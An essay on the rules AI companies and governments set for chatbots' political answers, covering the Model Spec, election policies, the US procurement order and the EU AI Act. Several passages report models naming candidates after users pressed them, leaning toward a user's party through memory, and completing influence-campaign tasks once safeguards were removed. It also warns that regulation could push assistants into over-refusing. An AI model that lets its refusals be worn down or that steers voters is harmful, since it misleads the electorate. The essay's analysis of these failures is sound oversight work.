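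In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz quotes a passage relevant to nudging, under which a model may point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. This seems to allow an assistant to ask a voter what they want from a tax system, but not to quietly soften a user's views on immigration.

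The new guidance on memory is less reassuring for politics. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling the model to use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and to do so silently or naturally where possible. This suits someone who wants a recipe without nuts, but the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's answers leaned very slightly further towards the user's party with memory switched on. A voter would have no way of knowing that last month's conversation had affected the answer. The audit didn't test the new guidance, so OpenAI may have reduced the problem or made it worse.

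A company's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average for following Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% for following OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Both companies have since replaced those models and rewritten the documents, so a new audit is needed to measure how well current models follow the current rules.

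### The tax question under each company's rules

The 2025 Model Spec includes an example very close to the voter's question, in which a user asks whether taxes should go up for the wealthy. In the answer OpenAI approves, one paragraph says that higher taxes could pay for public services and that supporters consider them fairer. The next says that they could discourage investment and drive wealthy people to move their money abroad. The answer ends with the goals that a decision has to balance, without making a recommendation.

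This is a fair summary of the debate, but it wouldn't help a reader much in choosing between two actual plans. It gives no tax rates, costs or estimates of how large the effects might be, so a reader can't tell whether the loss of investment would cancel most of the new revenue or hardly any of it. ChatGPT can search the web for those details, and under the Model Spec it should cite sources where appropriate, so a real answer could be much better than the example.

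The voter might add that they have two small children and ask the assistant to talk them out of supporting the tax cut. The Model Spec covers a similar case, in which a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer general arguments for the rival and information relevant to his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target. So ChatGPT could tell the voter what each plan would mean for a family with two children, but it shouldn't build a case around the voter's particular worries. The two are hard to separate, because choosing which facts matter to a parent is itself a kind of tailoring.

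This rule restricts personalisation, which added little to chatbots' persuasive effect in the experiments. The rule is still worth having because it forbids requests that would be wrong to fulfil even if the result persuaded no one. One of OpenAI's examples is a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

Claude should treat each plan equally thoroughly. If a supporter of the tax cut and a supporter of the childcare plan each asked for the best case for their side, Anthropic would want the two answers to match in effort and rigour. This would differ in practice from OpenAI's rule if one plan were much more popular or had much better evidence. Anthropic's principle, taken alone, would still require the same depth for both, and an honest answer would have to say which case was weaker.

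In Google's statement, Richardson discusses polling places, deadlines and results, but not how Gemini should compare two parties' policies. Voters can therefore only look at what Gemini does, and the statement gives them no standard for judging its slight liberal lean in Stray and colleagues' study or its greater caution with NPR's testers.

None of the three election statements addresses whether an assistant may name a candidate for a voter who has described their priorities. The Model Spec comes closest, with a rule that an assistant pressed to pick a side should remind the user that its response doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In the example, a user claims that they will be punished unless the assistant chooses, and the approved reply begins with an imaginary coin toss. The joke may work in an abstract debate, but NPR's testers asked about real races, and ChatGPT still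 named candidates.

### May a campaign use the models?

OpenAI's documents give campaigns conflicting rules. Bernard noticed in June that the company's election statement banned only "scaled campaign messaging" and welcomed other campaign work, while its formal policy banned political campaigning altogether. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibits "political campaigning" and lobbying in the same words as the version from a year earlier.

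OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to create campaign emails, texts or posts, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to groups of voters break the rule even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. The rule applies to every user, including people with no formal link to a campaign.

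The definition removes most of the contradiction for anyone who clicks the link. However, it isn't in the policy's list of changes, and the help page doesn't define lobbying, which also remains banned. A tenant who wants help writing to a councillor in support of rent control is doing something many people would call lobbying. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to ban this, since drafting is one of the main things people ask chatbots to do in politics, but the text doesn't make that clear.

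The ban on public campaign chatbots makes sense because conversations with such chatbots changed people's opinions in the experiments. But a chatbot that argued for free childcare without mentioning a party or a ballot measure wouldn't meet the definition of political campaigning, and most of the large persuasion experiments used issues like this. OpenAI might still act against it under the ban on lobbying or on manipulation. A campaign could also avoid the rule by using an openly available model.

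Enforcement is difficult even with OpenAI's own models. The Model Spec allows the assistant to write a speech supporting a candidate if it is for a general audience, but the assistant can't detect whether the user later emails it to 100,000 people. OpenAI says it monitors use and restricts or closes accounts that break the rules. An earlier ban seems to have had little effect, since the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised advertisements about a US election in around five minutes.

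Anthropic's political rules for Claude focus on deception. According to its April summary, nobody may use Claude to run deceptive campaigns, create fake content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud or mislead people about voting. In its tests, Anthropic counts writing campaign material as a legitimate request. This is in tension with the character traits listed in its 2025 article on political bias, some of which it had trained into Claude since early 2024. In one trait, Claude promises not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily argued one side in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Whether such behavior conflicts with the trait depends largely on the meaning of "unduly", which Anthropic does not define.

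The companies also disagree about political advertising. OpenAI, which began showing advertisements in some of its products in 2026, won't accept political ones in this election cycle. Google accepts election advertisements if the buyer passes an identity check, says who paid and discloses any synthetic content. Google then lists the advertisements in a public report, so opponents can see and answer them. In a chatbot, however, readers might mistake an advertisement beside an answer about tax for part of the advice. Richardson doesn't say whether election advertisements can appear next to Google's AI answers.

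### Getting voters to the right polling place

All three companies have put more work into the practical side of voting, and all three use Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles election rules with state and local officials. By 20 October, OpenAI had added the nonprofit's data on registration, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT across languages in the United States, with links to official sources. ChatGPT also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press for elections in the US and Brazil once polls close. Google announced that Gemini and the AI features in its search engine will use the same two sources. The plan also covers AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which Google was still not showing for election searches when Bernard checked in June.

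When someone asks Claude about voter registration or polling places, Anthropic shows a banner with a link to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. This design is more cautious because it keeps the official information separate from anything Claude writes. But it works only if the voter follows the link, and someone who has just read a confident answer may not bother.

These measures address mistakes that can make a person lose their vote, on questions that have clear right answers. In October, the study that McQue reported for NPR still found wrong and outdated answers about how to vote, though OpenAI's data may have arrived too late to affect the results.

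The statements contain little about accuracy on candidates and issues. Anthropic tested how often Claude searched the web when asked more than 200 questions about the midterms, each worded in three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. In the remaining cases, they answered from training data that might predate a candidate's entry into the race. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the pages may be wrong or one-sided.

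### Anthropic's tests of misuse

Anthropic published more test results on elections than the other two companies did. One test used 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate requests were included because a model could get full marks on the harmful ones by refusing everything. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake.

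The models scored lower in longer exchanges. Anthropic simulated conversations in which someone tries, step by step, to get help with an influence operation, meaning a coordinated effort to sway opinion through fake personas or invented content. Sonnet responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations and Opus in 94%. The two tests covered different requests, but the drop fits NPR's experience that refusals weaken when a user keeps going. The scores don't include the effect of the monitoring and further instructions that Anthropic adds after release.

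Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human guidance. With the usual safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic thinks the models would still need substantial human direction in practice. The refusals depend heavily on safeguards, which a group using an openly available model could remove.

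A company that tests its own models chooses the questions and decides what counts as appropriate. Outsiders can check Anthropic's bias test because the company published the method and the data. Its April statement doesn't offer the same for the 600 election requests. Withholding the harmful ones is understandable, since publishing them would help people get around the safeguards.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

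Far less was known about the other large companies. Bernard reported in June that Meta's 2026 election statement covered labels on AI-made advertisements, deceptive campaigns and the security of politicians' accounts, but listed no safeguards for its Meta AI assistant. The terms for Llama, its openly available model, prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. Microsoft still relied on commitments from before the 2024 elections, which barely covered its own chatbot beyond partnerships to bring reliable election sources into Bing. xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear election policy. Some of these companies may have published plans later in the campaign.

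It is hard to hold a company accountable for its AI's political answers without a public rule. When ChatGPT names a candidate or leans left on a neutral question, critics can cite OpenAI's Model Spec. When Convovo's researchers got Grok 4.7 to pick Republicans in most races, they had no xAI standard on elections to compare the result with. A rule can be short. Perplexity, a smaller company, simply prohibits political campaigns from using its AI search service.

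### What do the companies know about changed minds?

The published rules deal mainly with misuse, voting logistics and bias. These are real problems, and the companies' measures against them are mostly sensible. But the bias tests score the text of an answer, not its effect on readers. Shu and colleagues found a small difference in opinions between people who read one accurate text and people who read another, and no rule in these documents would have caught it.

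None of the three election statements reports how ordinary conversations affect users' opinions or votes. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to avoid manipulating people or hiding viewpoints to push them in one direction, and Anthropic says it wants answers that don't steer users, but neither gives figures on whether users' views change. The numbers the companies have released describe what users ask and how the model answers, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT responses are biased and Anthropic's count of people who ask Claude how to vote.

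Companies have decent reasons to be cautious about measuring users' political opinions. They would have to ask users about their politics, and many users would not want a company to have the answers. A company that knew which replies swayed voters would also have a valuable tool for swaying them. And a change of opinion isn't a fault in itself.

A study with volunteers could avoid most of these problems. An outside team could randomly assign some users to research an election with the assistant and others to use whatever they normally would, then ask both groups about the facts and their voting intentions some weeks later. If the assistant's users knew more, and their voting intentions hadn't shifted in a common direction beyond what the facts explained, that would be better evidence of neutrality than a slightly better bias score. If they had shifted towards one party, the study would have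 found an effect that the company's present tests can't detect.

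## Who should decide how assistants handle politics?

An outside team would need the company's permission to run such a study, because the company controls the assistant and its conversation records. The company also controls the default answer to the tax question, which voters in many countries read but had no say in. Governments, panels of citizens and users could take over some of that power, and each approach has been tried at least on a small scale.

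### Companies and their owners

The case for leaving the decision with companies is partly practical. A company can correct a wrong polling date within hours, faster than any legislature could act. If several companies each set their own rules, no single authority controls every answer. But this protects voters only if the companies don't adjust their models to suit whoever is in power.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* offers some evidence that most of them hadn't by autumn 2025. Researchers at the Washington think tank tested five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They used the 62-statement Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz. They asked each question three times in new chats and pressed a chatbot up to five times if it declined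 to answer. They compared the results with those of a similar test from 2024.

The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, except Grok, which had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass. Gemini always refused to answer. The researchers think further training is the most likely cause of Grok's shift. In July 2025, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who owns Grok's maker, replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

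An owner can therefore change one answer overnight, though changing a model's overall politics seems harder. The same Grok scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Quizzes like these are also a poor guide to the answers voters read, since few people ask a chatbot to rate how strongly it agrees with a statement.

The other companies' models may have kept the same political lean because the companies hadn't yet retrained them, not because they resisted pressure. A conservative user would find little comfort in a left lean that didn't change. The test also doesn't show what happened after December 2025, when the US government issued detailed contract rules on political bias.

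The main weakness of company control is that it depends on the company's continued goodwill. Grok's users had no vote on Musk's fix and no way to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their rules than xAI has, but they can rewrite those rules too.

### What the US government requires of the models it buys

Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a government can enforce its rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means that models don't favour "ideological dogmas", and that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments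 or can readily see them.

The order covers government purchases, so it neither protects nor restricts a voter at home who asks ChatGPT about two tax plans. It also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. The order could still affect that voter indirectly, because a company that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

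*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency that needs more assurance can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office, which Vought directs, extends it.

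Under the order, sellers may satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by handing over its system prompt. Read literally, this could allow an openly partisan model to qualify. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter. By default, the model may not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", and the department can withhold payment if the seller fails to fix a problem. But the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is also a viewpoint, so a model that calls it false follows the truth-seeking principle but, on a literal reading, breaks the neutrality principle.

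### Neutral by whose definition?

The obvious danger is that a government will define neutrality in its own favour, and the 2025 order shows how. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Some of the faults it lists under DEI, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, would be faults by anyone's standard. It also criticises a real case in which an image generator changed the race of historical figures. But the list includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How much these concepts explain about American life is contested, with evidence on several sides. An official who applied the list literally could mark down an assistant for accurately summarising research on hiring discrimination.

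Later texts dropped DEI as an example. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, included it in a draft contract clause in March 2026 and removed it in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft kept the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still had serious complaints about that draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

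The final clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase and asks sellers to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the seller dealt with performance problems.

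The wording became less partisan, but officials gained more discretion. Each administration can now decide what counts as ideological content, and a company that fears losing a contract may try to guess what it will decide. In the clause's defence, any customer may stop using a product it dislikes, and the GSA is not fining anyone or banning a model from public sale. The same language would be much more dangerous in a law covering every assistant.

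### When does Europe treat a chatbot as influencing votes?

The European Union's AI Act covers products sold to the public. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote. *Recital 62* explains that this is meant to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must assess and reduce the risks and show that the systems work accurately.

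Those duties don't yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Whether ChatGPT or Claude will fall under point 8(b) depends largely on the word "intended". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the maker's stated purpose, not the actual effect on voters. Point 8(b) would therefore cover a party's campaign chatbot that persuaded nobody, but not a popular assistant whose unintended slant moved 150,000 votes.

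The draft guidelines, some of which European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) quotes and analyses, sort the main cases roughly like this:

| System | High-risk under point 8(b)? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a party uses to win support for a candidate | Yes |
| AI tool that matches a voter's views with parties | Yes |
| Questionnaire with fixed scoring | No, because it isn't legally an AI system |
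| Election authority's chatbot on when and where to vote | No |
| General assistant that clearly declines to give voting advice | No |
| General assistant without such a safeguard | Apparently yes |

The European Partnership for Democracy, a network that campaigns on democratic rights, infers the last row from the others and complains that the Commission has obscured the point instead of stating a rule. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) supports a similar reading. The law firm reads the draft as saying that a general-purpose system may count as intended for high-risk uses unless its maker clearly excludes them, and that a broad disclaimer isn't enough. However, foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of a system's purpose.

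It is unclear which of these two rules covers refusals that users can get around. NPR's testers got candidate lists out of most chatbots by claiming to be in a hurry. A regulator could conclude that the safeguard was inadequate, while the company could reply that the testers were misusing its product. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026, and they would be much more useful if they settled which rule applies.

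The draft could also encourage companies to refuse too much. Its example of a safe chatbot gives "only neutral, factual, and informational content", such as links to the candidates' official websites. An assistant that sets out the best case for each tax plan does more than that, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The Commission could avoid this by adding balanced policy explanations to its list of exempt uses, since the risk the draft describes comes from personal recommendations and campaigning.

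### Letting the public write the rules

If deliberative democrats are right that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, the public has a good claim to help set the rules for how assistants handle politics. Meta and Anthropic both consulted the public in 2023.

Meta's Community Forum took place over a weekend in October. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals for chatbots. The forum followed Fishkin's deliberative polling method, and panels of competing experts answered the small groups' questions. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating. These are some of the results, as the percentage of participants who supported each proposal afterwards:

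| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |
| Use those perspectives whatever the organisations' human rights record | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| Cite local media and national guidance even against the chatbot maker's values | 62 | 71 | 75 | 64 |
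| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |

Several of the forum's answers are relevant to elections, though none of its twelve questions was about them. Majorities in all four countries wanted local sources to take priority over the company's own values. In every country, more people opposed the hidden use of past conversations than supported it, and support fell during the discussions. OpenAI's newer guidance fits poorly with this result, because it tells models to silently use what they know about a user where that feels natural.

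The public's choices could also make assistants worse at discussing politics. Participants preferred chatbots to be inoffensive by default, and no more than 41% in any country wanted an assistant to be free to discuss topics, or speak in ways, that some people might find offensive. Those topics could easily include abortion and immigration. If Meta had applied this preference strictly, its assistant might have refused to answer the questions on which voters most need to hear both sides.

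Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI through Pol.is. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in the company's own constitution at the time. The public version put more weight on objectivity, and one of its principles was to provide balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation.

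The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but its political leanings were about the same. Asking for balance in a constitution apparently doesn't produce it, at least with 2023 training methods. The voting method also left out statements that split the participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This is a reasonable way to find shared rules, and people who disagree about tax can still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. But it doesn't help a company decide on rules that the public disputes.

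Neither exercise bound the company that ran it. Meta chose the countries and kept the final decision. Anthropic treated its project as research and later said it had added one of the project's principles, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. A company could give such a panel real influence by promising beforehand to adopt its recommendations or publish its reasons for rejecting them.

Anyone who consults the public still has to decide which public to ask. In Meta's forum, 77% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to draw on perspectives from the country that made them, compared with 48% of Spaniards. The pollsters also had to interview more than 16,000 people to get 1,545 participants. They weighted the results by age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

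### Choosing among partisan, neutral and public assistants

Perhaps assistants don't all need to follow the same rules. Newspapers in many democracies take sides, and readers who dislike one can buy another. A market with conservative, progressive and neutral assistants would limit the damage any one owner could do, and users would at least not mistake an openly partisan assistant for an impartial one. Such a market might also fit Mouffe's view of democracy as a contest between adversaries.

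Brookings tested two early products of such a market, and neither was impressive. Gab's Arya was reliably conservative, rating Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but its answers varied 42.5% of the time when the researchers repeated a question. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet came out left of centre on both quizzes, so someone who chose it for its politics would not have got what the brand suggested. According to Brookings, this is because Truth Search runs on Perplexity's search service and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources.

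Better products would fix that, but they wouldn't make users good judges of slant. In Stray and colleagues' study, people rated a one-sided answer they agreed with about as fair as a balanced one, so an assistant could win customers by agreeing with them and calling it fairness. The voter and the sister might then come to dinner with different estimates of what the childcare plan costs, each from a source that one trusts and the other dismisses. They would have to agree on the cost before they could discuss values.

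This hasn't happened on a large scale. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than Grok. The risk is a reason to let people choose an assistant's perspective without letting them choose its facts. A progressive assistant could open with the argument for childcare and a conservative one with the argument for lower taxes, as long as both gave the same cost estimates and could state the other side's case when asked.

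A publicly run assistant could supply that common ground. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. It shows that public institutions can build a model without a large AI company. But somebody would still have to turn Apertus into an election service and write its default answers. If a minister wrote them, a public assistant would bring back the problem with the US order in a worse form. The assistant would need secure funding and a board that the government of the day can't dismiss, as good public broadcasters have. Even then some voters would distrust it, so it should probably be one choice among several.

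### What outsiders need in any case

As a customer, the US government has already obtained much of the oversight of AI companies that voters lack. The Department of Energy's contract clause requires sellers to describe, on request, the system prompts that materially affect a model's behaviour. Sellers must also recheck the model's neutrality every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect it. The General Services Administration requires sellers to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. Voters, candidates and journalists can demand none of this, though they use the same companies' models.

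Publishing rules is the easiest practice to extend. Every company with a widely used assistant should say how the assistant handles contested questions, whether it will name a candidate, and what happens to its memory of a user's politics. The company should keep old versions of these rules online so that critics can see what changed before an election.

Checking whether a model follows the rules requires independent testing. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised Vought's guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Brookings wants a shared standard that third parties can test, and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have not been open about their own bias tests. That criticism is fairer to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which has published its method and data. But even a fully published test is of limited use if outsiders can't run it on the product people use. Convovo tested models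 through the developers' interface and got recommendations that the consumer apps refused to give. Auditors should be able to test the consumer apps with search and memory switched on, and to see anonymous statistics on the political questions people ask. They also need the right to publish without the company's approval, and preferably an income that doesn't depend on its goodwill.

An audit in September is little evidence of how an assistant behaves in October if the company has changed the model in between. Companies should therefore announce changes to their political rules in advance, especially near an election, and keep the previous model available so that auditors can ask both versions the same questions. Urgent corrections should be exempt from advance notice. If an assistant is sending people to the wrong polling place, the company should fix it at once and record the change in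 a public log the same day.
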